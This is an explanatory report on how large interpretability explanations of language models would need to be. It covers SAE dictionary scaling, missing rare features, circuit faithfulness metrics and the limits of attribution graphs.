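Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error when k stays at 32, and that their error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. The dictionary sizes above are therefore not a fixed target for frontier models. It is hard to use this finding to make a forecast because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size and Anthropic has not published Claude 3 Sonnet's, so outsiders cannot work out how many latents either dictionary had per parameter.

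More recent results on open models show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, was 79.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. These runs cover one model family and one dictionary size, at comparable layers near the middle of each model.

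Their main experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 latents, far smaller than those on GPT-4 and Claude. With the largest training budget and 32 active latents on average, the best explained variance for each size was 65.3%, 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0%. Each doubling of the dictionary added less than the one before. The fitted curve is

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 D^−0.486 − (a penalty for limited data)

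where D is the dictionary size, apparently in thousands of latents, since the fitted values match the data only in those units. The ceiling of 76% is close to the 80% implied by Gao and colleagues' floor for GPT-4 with the same number of active latents. The two studies disagree about how fast SAEs approach it. Halving the gap due to dictionary size takes about four times as many latents in the Llama fit and 71 times as many in the GPT-4 fit.

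Nobody has explained this difference. The models and training methods both differ. Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries also span only a factor of eight in size, which makes it hard to distinguish a slow approach to a high limit from a fast approach to a low one.

The study mainly examines how much data an SAE needs. If tokens were sampled independently, a feature that occurs with probability p would be missing from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would be missing from about 37% of billion-token samples. An SAE cannot learn a feature that is missing from its training sample, even if it trains on that sample repeatedly.

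To find out how often activations can be reused in training, Koriagin and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations. Explained variance rose with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. With the largest amount of training, reaching the plateau took about 20 million distinct activations for the smallest dictionary and 160 million for the largest, or about 1,250 per latent in both cases. If that ratio held, a dictionary with a billion latents would need 1.25 trillion distinct activations. Each Llama-3.1 8B activation takes up 8 kibibytes, so storing them would require about 10 petabytes.

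That projection extends the trend nearly 8,000 times beyond the largest dictionary tested, and it relies on measurements from single training runs. The plateau appears when the dictionary's size is fixed and is higher for larger dictionaries, so it isn't evidence that the SAE has run out of features to find.

### How common a concept must be

The most direct evidence about missing features comes from checking dictionaries for specific concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did this by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recording the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then explained what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

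Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Concepts whose names appeared more often in the training data were more likely to have a latent. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency above which concepts tended to have latents was similar in all four categories.

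In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a dictionary with 12 million working latents has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in every 12 million tokens. Researchers would need about a billion working latents to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

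The rule rests on three dictionaries from one layer of one model. The team chose concepts that a single unambiguous word could express and counted how often the word appeared, which is only a rough guide to how often the model represents the concept. The SAEs also learned from text much like Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was rare for Claude too. When a concept had no latent, the team therefore could not tell whether the dictionary was incomplete because the SAE had seen too few examples to learn Claude's feature, or whether Claude had never developed a separate feature for the SAE to find.

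### The missing features

In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argues that most features may still be missing. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which he says has 13 million features, includes features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also knows about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about which streets cross. Olah supposes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion in one layer, with the missing ones much rarer than those already found.

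Olah makes the same argument about little-known people, himself included. Models may also have features that are each used to recall one memorised passage. There could be many of these, each extremely rare. Olah compares all these rare features to dark matter, which astronomers could detect only by its influence. He thinks they might be the vast majority of features, though he considers them less important because they seldom occur. He says features below some frequency may be impossible to recover unless someone finds a much more efficient method.

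The weakest step in the argument is from knowledge to features, because Claude can know about a coffee shop without having a feature for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this point about New York City, which a model could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. A model could similarly represent a coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, type of business and name. The dictionary would then need fewer entries than Olah suggests. But the model would still have to store the facts about the shop somewhere, so a complete account of the model would have to describe them in the connections between features.

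The factor of one hundred also applies a guess about one city to the whole dictionary. Features for grammar or computer code may have far fewer undiscovered related features. But even some fairly well-known London boroughs have no latent of their own, and the estimate is meant as a minimum. It is mainly useful for showing how quickly the list grows if models have separate features for the small things they know.

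### How fast the shortfall shrinks

If the rare features exist and SAEs find the most common ones first, how many latents would it take to capture nearly all the features? Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among the model's features.

In their simplest case, each feature is either fully present or absent. One latent is enough to capture it, and a second would add nothing. The SAE does best by giving one latent to each of the N most common features. Suppose also that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), where a larger α means that features become rare more quickly. The total frequency of the features without a latent, which can be called the missed mass, is then proportional to

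Σ i^−(1+α) for all i > N ≈ ∫ x^−(1+α) dx from N to ∞ = N^−α / α

The missed mass therefore falls as N^−α. If α is 0.5, four times as many latents halve the missed mass, and 100 times as many cut it to a tenth.

Under these assumptions the list of features is infinite, so the missed mass never reaches zero and researchers have to decide how much they can accept. The missed mass measures how often missing features occur, which is a poor guide to how many are missing. A dictionary could catch 99% of all occurrences and still lack most of the features.

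The required size depends heavily on α, and the available estimates of α vary widely. Michaud and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate it. The first uses how often latents activate in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs. The second, which they call highly speculative, assumes that language models themselves learn features in order of frequency. α would then equal the exponent in the scaling law that relates a language model's loss to its number of parameters. Two earlier studies estimated this exponent at 0.07 and 0.34. The SAE error curves above give two more values for α, assuming that all the error above the floor comes from missing features.

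| Source of the estimate | α | Increase in latents needed to cut the missed mass to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, as Michaud and colleagues read it | 0.5 to 0.7 | 27 to 100 times |
| Koriagin and colleagues' fit for Llama-3.1 8B | 0.49 | about 110 times |
| Language-model scaling law, higher estimate | 0.34 | about 870 times |
| Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, k = 32 | 0.16 | about 1.4 million times |
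| Language-model scaling law, lower estimate | 0.07 | about 190 trillion times |

The Gemma Scope estimate looks wrong. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents by how often they activate and found that frequency falls as rank to the power of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another. They take this to mean that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7, but by their own formula the exponent should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative. A negative α cannot hold over the whole list, because the frequencies would add up to infinity, so the curve must get steeper somewhere beyond the range they measured, which ran from the 100th to the 10,000th latent. Until someone measures that part of the curve, 0.5 is best treated as a convenient example.

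The concept test on Claude 3 Sonnet also suggests a lower α. In the simple model, the rarest feature in a dictionary has a frequency proportional to N^−(1+α). If α were 0.5, an 11-fold increase in working latents should lower the cutoff nearly 40-fold. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the cutoff was roughly inversely proportional to the number of working latents, which implies an α near zero. Frequencies would then follow Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth.

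Under Zipf's law, coverage improves very slowly as the dictionary grows. If a layer had a trillion features that followed this law, a dictionary of the 12 million most common would miss about 40% of all feature occurrences, and one of the 1.2 billion most common would still miss about 24%. The test covered only named concepts, so other features may become rare faster. However, this is the only estimate here based on checking which concepts a dictionary contains, and it is less encouraging than 0.5.

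### When one feature takes up many latents

We have assumed so far that each new latent represents a new feature, which may be too optimistic. Some features may be manifolds, meaning that they vary continuously along several dimensions. A model could represent times of the week as points on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. An SAE can cover such a circle with a few latents that each respond to a wide arc, or with many that each respond to a narrow one. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. An SAE may therefore use new latents to refine a common feature instead of learning a rare one.

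To see how much this could matter, they suppose that giving n_i latents to feature i leaves a loss of n_i^−β for that feature. A small β means that extra latents keep helping, but only a little each time. The SAE has to minimise

Σ p_i n_i^−β, subject to Σ n_i = N

where p_i is the frequency of feature i. At the best allocation, moving one latent from any feature to any other brings no benefit, so p_i n_i^−(1+β) must be the same for every feature. This gives

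n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, the allocation falls off slowly enough for rare features to get their share, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the exponent is steeper than −1. The most common features then each take a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The search reaches its limit at the feature whose allocation has dropped to one latent. The number of features found therefore grows as

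D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. Finding ten times as many features then takes about 23 times as many latents, and finding 100 times as many features takes more than 500 times as many. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature would use up about 30% of the latents. With Olah's factor of one hundred, the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer would need to grow from 12 million working latents to more than 6 billion.

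Even one manifold feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple, with α at 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all covered the manifold.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real features. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, SAEs kept improving with more latents up to at least 10,000, and β was about 0.05. But real features also vary in strength, so their activations spread towards and away from the centre instead of lying on a thin shell. When Michaud and colleagues added this variation, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in real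 models.

They also looked for signs that trained SAEs use thousands of latents to cover one manifold. If so, many latents should point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Few did in Gemma Scope, and in the SAE they examined closely, the near-duplicates were paired with dead latents. SAEs trained on an image model had more close neighbours, though those may be simple copies of one another. The researchers say they do not know whether real SAEs waste latents in this way, because they know neither the true frequencies of features nor the geometry of real manifolds.

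The model also assumes that each latent represents only one feature, which is often untrue in real SAEs, and that different features occupy perpendicular directions, which is untrue under superposition.

### Does the count level off?

A larger dictionary often splits one latent from a smaller dictionary into several, which researchers call feature splitting. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a "San Francisco" latent in the smallest of three dictionaries corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contain new latents, such as a group about earthquakes that appeared in the two larger dictionaries and had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. A raw count of latents does not distinguish new latents from split ones.

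Absorption causes a different problem. An SAE might have one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Since the SAE is trained to use few latents at once, the first may not activate on "short", and the second then represents both pieces of information. A reader who relied on the first latent's description would not know about the exception. More training data does not necessarily help. In Koriagin and colleagues' tests, absorption tended to rise with the number of distinct activations for two of the three dictionary sizes, even as reconstruction improved.

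If features can keep splitting indefinitely, the number of features in a model may be like the length of a coastline, which grows as the ruler gets shorter. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison and tests it on a small network with 64 neurons. The network learned to report whether each of three groups of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones, so the number of meaningful features was limited and known in advance. The researchers trained SAEs with dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times the number of neurons.

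They did not count latents directly. They computed each latent's share p_i of the total activation and then calculated the number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If 50 latents have equal shares of the activation, F is 50. If a few latents account for most of it, F is much lower, however many others there are.

With a strong enough penalty on active latents, the feature count F stopped rising as the dictionary grew. With a penalty ten times weaker, it kept rising over the whole range, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. With the strongest penalty, the SAE suppressed features altogether. Whether the count levels off therefore depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Bereska and colleagues could check the result against a known task in this network, but no such check exists for a language model. They advise against relying on absolute counts and recommend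 comparing networks that have gone through the same procedure.

A language model also has the long tail of rare features that the bit-counting network lacked, and these features barely affect F. In a layer of Pythia-70m, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but F was only 5,600. Even if a model had infinitely many features, all equally strong when present and with frequencies following the power law above with α = 0.5, F would still level off at about 25. A plateau in F on a language model would therefore be compatible with a small number of features, billions of them, or infinitely many.

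## How much of a model's behaviour do these explanations leave out?

Current explanations of language models leave out a large part of what the models do. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with their largest SAE's reconstruction, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable substitute, and the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Scores above 90% are also common in this research, and the GPT-4 reconstruction gets 98.2% by one measure. The figures differ largely because researchers score explanations in different ways.

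### Ways to score an explanation

For a circuit, researchers often use the normalised logit difference, which gave the 87% for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. It compares the right answer's lead in the circuit with its lead in the full model:

score = (circuit's lead ÷ full model's lead) × 100%

A score above 100% means the right answer has a larger lead in the circuit than in the full model. A negative score means the wrong answer is ahead.

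Ordinary text does not come with one right and one wrong answer, so researchers who test SAEs usually measure the model's loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Substituting an SAE's reconstruction for the real activations raises the loss. Researchers compare that rise with the damage from a cruder ablation, such as setting the activations to zero:

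share of loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) ÷ (L_ablated − L_model)

A third measure, top-1 agreement, is how often the explanation and the model have the same most probable next token. It is easy to understand but ignores all the less probable tokens. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model's graph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's output distribution. Matching the most probable token may therefore require much less of the model than matching all the probabilities, which KL divergence measures.

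Causal scrubbing is stricter because it tests what researchers think each part does as well as which parts they list. They start with a hypothesis about what information each part uses, then replace everything that should be irrelevant under that hypothesis with activations from other, randomly chosen inputs. For example, if a head is supposed to use only the position of the repeated name, they can give it activations from any sentence with the repeated name in the same position. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

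*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls causal scrubbing rigorous but often intractable. Causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip the attention heads or pass through one of 12, and then skip the MLP or pass through it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths in total, before counting token positions. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, has remarked that every method scores zero on the strictest metrics.

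### The same circuit under different tests

Miller and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit in several ways, without changing the circuit or the model. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%.

Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads and used average activations. Ablating individual edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Scores fell when the averages were replaced with activations from single sentences, and also when ablation was applied at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which specified edges at particular positions, had a median score well over 100%. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

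The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 logits on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. If we average the leads and then divide, the circuit scores 100%, but if we compute a percentage for each prompt and then average, it scores 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first.

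The example also shows that a good average can hide poor results on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's lead is close to zero. Because the circuit fails to reproduce the behaviour on so many prompts, Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

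These tests can give different answers that are both right, because each type of ablation defines a different task. The team checked this on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the right circuit was not in doubt. One program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". The model for this program has an edge that carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activations with those from another input leaves that information intact, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. Similarly, a test of GPT-2 small with zeros covers the parts that make the model output a name at all, while a test with averages covers only the parts that determine which name.

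"A circuit that keeps 80% of performance" is not a fixed standard for projecting circuit size, because the percentage depends on the ablation method. Tigges and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues each used one ablation method across their Pythia models, so this problem does not invalidate the trends within either study. But circuit sizes from studies with different ablations should not be put on one curve. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

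*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses formal tests, rather than a single percentage, to check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

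### A high percentage of a large gap

A more basic weakness is that the share of loss recovered depends on the ablated model's loss. Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats and an SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.5. The table shows the share recovered by this reconstruction for four hypothetical values of the ablated model's loss.

| Loss of the ablated model | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 12 nats | 95% |
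| 7 nats | 90% |
| 4 nats | 75% |
| 3 nats | 50% |

Zero ablation tends to produce figures like those in the top row because the later layers never received an all-zero input during training. The model's predictions collapse, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues make this criticism of their own 98.2%, which they report only for completeness. They prefer to express the damage in terms of training compute.

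### Stating the damage as training compute

To calculate the compute-equivalent loss, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the new loss. They then use a scaling curve, which relates loss to training compute for models of the same kind, to find how much compute an intact model would need to reach that loss. Finally, they divide this by the compute used to train the original model. For GPT-4 and the dictionary of 16 million latents, the result was 10%, so the substitution raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

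To see how a small rise in loss can be worth so much compute, suppose that loss follows the curve

L(C) = E + A C^−γ

where C is training compute and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, R. If a substitution raises the loss by δ, the equivalent share of compute is

C′/C = (R ÷ (R + δ))^(1/γ)

The table applies this to a rise of 0.05 nats, assuming for illustration that γ is 0.15. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 100 times as much compute.

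| Training compute, relative to the first model | Reducible loss | Equivalent compute after a rise of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 72% |
| about 100 | 0.5 nats | 53% |
| about 10,000 | 0.25 nats | 30% |
| about 1 million | 0.125 nats | 11% |

The same rise in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of training compute in a better model, because each further improvement takes more compute. An explanation keeps the same compute-equivalent score only if the loss it adds shrinks in proportion to the model's reducible loss. If an SAE kept adding 0.05 nats in each new generation of models, the share of the loss it recovered would stay nearly constant, but its compute-equivalent score would fall from 72% to 11%.

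By the same formula, GPT-4's two scores can describe the same damage. With γ at 0.15, a tenfold cut in compute raises the reducible loss by 41%. If GPT-4's reducible loss were 0.5 nats, the SAE would have added about 0.2 nats. For those 0.2 nats to be the missing 1.8%, zero ablation would have to add about 11.5 nats. That is the total loss of a model guessing at random from 100,000 tokens, so the ablated model would be somewhat worse than random, and 98.2% is not an impressive score against a baseline that bad.

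Compute equivalents are sensitive to the scaling curve. If γ were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the second model in the table would keep 15% of its compute, not 53%. A compute equivalent is also an average over text, and a model damaged by an SAE may not have the same weaknesses as a smaller intact model. For example, it might still write fluent prose but lose its knowledge of obscure facts if the dictionary lacks the rare features that represent them.

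The GPT-4 figure also comes from a substitution in only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, tested on passages of 64 tokens. An explanation of the whole model would have to replace many layers, and errors in one would feed into the next.

### What an SAE's error contains

A dictionary with more latents adds less loss, but this improvement may have a limit. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, the added loss follows a power law in the reconstruction error. Their fitted error curve for GPT-4 has a floor, so the added loss should have one too, unless the relationship changes at larger sizes. Whether a bigger dictionary would help depends on what the remaining error consists of.

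Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied that error in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran about 247,000 tokens of text through publicly available SAEs and subtracted each reconstruction from the real activation to get an error vector. They then fitted a linear formula on 150,000 of the tokens to predict the error from the activation, and tested it on the rest.

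If the errors were random noise, the formula could not predict them. It typically predicted about half of the variation in the error vector, and a similar formula predicted more than 90% of the variation in the vector's squared length. Results for individual SAEs ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

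Engels and colleagues divide the error into linear error, which is the part the formula predicts, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude in dictionary size when the number of active latents was about the same. Nonlinear error fell somewhat in other layers, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. From the middle-layer trend, they expect both kinds of error to remain even in very large SAEs.

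Engels and colleagues present several pieces of evidence that the nonlinear error does not consist of rare features that the SAEs have not yet learned, like the ones Olah compares to dark matter. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length should be easy to predict from the activation, but this was harder for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one existing SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are small and come from the errors of a single SAE, so they suggest but do not establish that the two parts of the error differ in kind.

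The evidence that nonlinear error affects behaviour is more direct. Adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. A better procedure for choosing which latents to activate cut the SAE's total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

For a complete explanation, whether error levels off above zero would matter more than how fast it falls as dictionaries grow. A large enough dictionary will eventually reach any target if error keeps falling towards zero, even slowly. But if error levels off at a floor above zero, no dictionary of that design will reach a target below it. If that floor left about the same added loss in each new generation of models, the compute-equivalent score would get worse with each generation, as in the table above, however large the dictionaries became.

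The floor has appeared only in SAEs of particular designs with a fixed number of active latents. Allowing more active latents lowers it but makes the explanation of each token more complicated. Engels and colleagues also reduced the error in one layer by up to about 10% by predicting it from the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the network. They conclude that SAEs may need improvements other than an increase in size.

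### Replacing every MLP at once

An SAE rewrites a model's activations but does not explain how the model computed them. A transcoder explains more of this computation. It predicts an MLP's output from its input through a dictionary of sparsely active latents, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

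The largest dictionary for their 18-layer model had 10 million latents across all layers. The team substituted it for the MLPs and left the attention layers unchanged. The top prediction of this replacement model matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The team used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removed the easiest predictions, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The test is also demanding because an error in any layer can ruin the final output.

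The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku's largest dictionary had 30 million latents, three times as many as the 18-layer model's, and an average of 235 were active per token instead of 88. Its reconstruction error was still higher, at 21.7% compared with 11.5%, so a full replacement of Haiku's MLPs seems likely to do worse than 50%.

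To study a particular prompt, the researchers switch to a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns at the values the original model computed and add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this match is no evidence that the explanation is complete, because the error nodes supply everything that is missing.

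Ameisen and colleagues therefore also changed activations in both the original and the local model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew over subsequent layers. Larger dictionaries did not help, and the errors in the size of the effects became worse. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the replacement computes its outputs the way the model does.

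The researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the error nodes contribute to one predicted token. They score each graph in two ways. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that travels along paths without error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from something other than errors, so paths that contain some error still count in part. For one prompt that the team offers as representative, the 18-layer model's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

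These scores are for full graphs, which can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Before reading a graph, researchers remove its less influential nodes and count them as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the team reports how completeness depends on the number of nodes that remain:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
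| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 28 extra nodes add 12 percentage points, while the last 99 add 4. The default setting keeps 55 nodes, so a forecast based on graphs of the size people usually read would understate the size of a more complete explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers interpreted smaller circuits than the ones they had scored, and the interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

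### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They say that success is hard to quantify but that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The team chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this does not mean that they can explain a quarter of Haiku's behaviour. They add that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

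An incomplete dictionary also makes negative results hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that latents for a rhyming word were active before Haiku began writing the line. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the dictionary may have lacked a latent for the planned word.

The largest omission is attention. Because the graphs use frozen attention patterns, they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that attention went to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". The missing step is the essential one, and researchers already understood it from older work on induction heads.

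Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended and picks option B, 1945, the graph traces the answer to the letter B and leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and they confirmed that these affect the choice. They still had to guess at much of the mechanism.

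Explaining attention would make the explanations considerably larger. A head's attention score depends on pairs of latents, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. With about a hundred active latents at each token, a single head has about 10,000 pairs for every two tokens.

The graphs also show only active latents, although a model's answer can depend on a latent staying inactive. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about someone it has learned little about, a researcher would have to explain why those latents were inactive. Tens of millions of latents are inactive on any prompt, and the graph does not show which of them matter. Ameisen and colleagues find latents that might matter by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan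 and one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

The method can fail on unusual inputs. In one example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders learn from typical text, so their explanations may be least complete for the unfamiliar inputs that worry safety researchers most.

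### Measurements on newer models

Anthropic's estimate, one prompt in four, dates from March 2025. More recent measurements come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and their tests differ too much to show whether explanations are becoming more complete.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 100 prompts, and reports replacement scores of 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness scores of 0.889 to 0.902. The prompts for the larger model were also harder, so its lower replacement scores may not mean that bigger models are harder to explain. The Qwen3 researchers left out common words and predictions of which the model was nearly certain, while one *CLT-Forge* example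 is a prompt for the opposite of "large".

The Qwen3 researchers also excluded any prompt in which the correct token had already appeared. This removes simple copying, which attribution graphs explain badly because it depends on attention. Their comparison shows that a graph can score better without a better reconstruction. The design with the worst reconstruction error came second on replacement score. The paper attributes this to the design's 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others. The extra latents gave influence more routes around the error nodes.

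*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups the replacement score with reconstruction error and argues that researchers should also run the whole substituted model and compare its predictions with the original's. Despite its name, the replacement score does not measure how often those predictions agree, so the Qwen3 scores of about 0.6 do not show whether agreement has improved on the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues measured.

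*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does run such a comparison, on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The replacement for the smallest model matched the original's top prediction 98.7% of the time. However, the researchers used their own prompts about storing and retrieving information, 50 for each stage of the process. Matching the original may be much easier on these prompts than on varied text chosen because the model's predictions were uncertain.

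Outside researchers have limited means to run the same test on larger models. *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's public collection of SAEs and transcoders, covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters but includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

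## Do better search methods, other units and sparser training shrink the explanations?

All three shrink the explanations, often by more than tenfold. Researchers have used better search methods to find circuits that reproduce a model's answers equally well with a fortieth as many edges, and have shrunk other circuits about a hundredfold by choosing better units. In models trained with almost all their weights at zero, some circuits are small enough to draw in full. But these reductions come from narrow tasks, and the smallest circuits belong to small models that researchers designed to have them. The reductions show that many measured sizes are too high, but not how large an explanation of a frontier model would be.

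### Every measured size is an upper bound

When a search finds a circuit that passes a faithfulness test, the circuit's size is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that would pass the same test with the same units and inputs. For example, if the search finds a passing circuit with 2,000 edges, one with 1,000 might also pass.

Researchers can check a circuit for surplus edges, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* does for six published circuits. But a circuit without surplus edges isn't necessarily the smallest. Suppose a model can produce an answer by two separate routes, one with three edges and one with five. A search that cuts the short route first keeps the long one. The resulting circuit has no surplus edges, because removing any of the five breaks the behaviour, but a three-edge circuit would also have worked.

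To be sure of having the smallest circuit, researchers would have to rule out every smaller one. Pythia-1.4b's graph has 80,581 edges, so the number of possible circuits has more than 24,000 digits. That is too many to check one by one, and there may be no shortcut that always works. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of the problem are intractable even for simple networks, meaning that, as far as anyone knows, the time needed to solve them exactly grows too fast to be practical. Some versions stay intractable even when an approximate answer would do. These results concern the worst case, and circuits in trained language models may be easier to find. Still, researchers who use today's methods on large models cannot tell how far their circuits are from the smallest.

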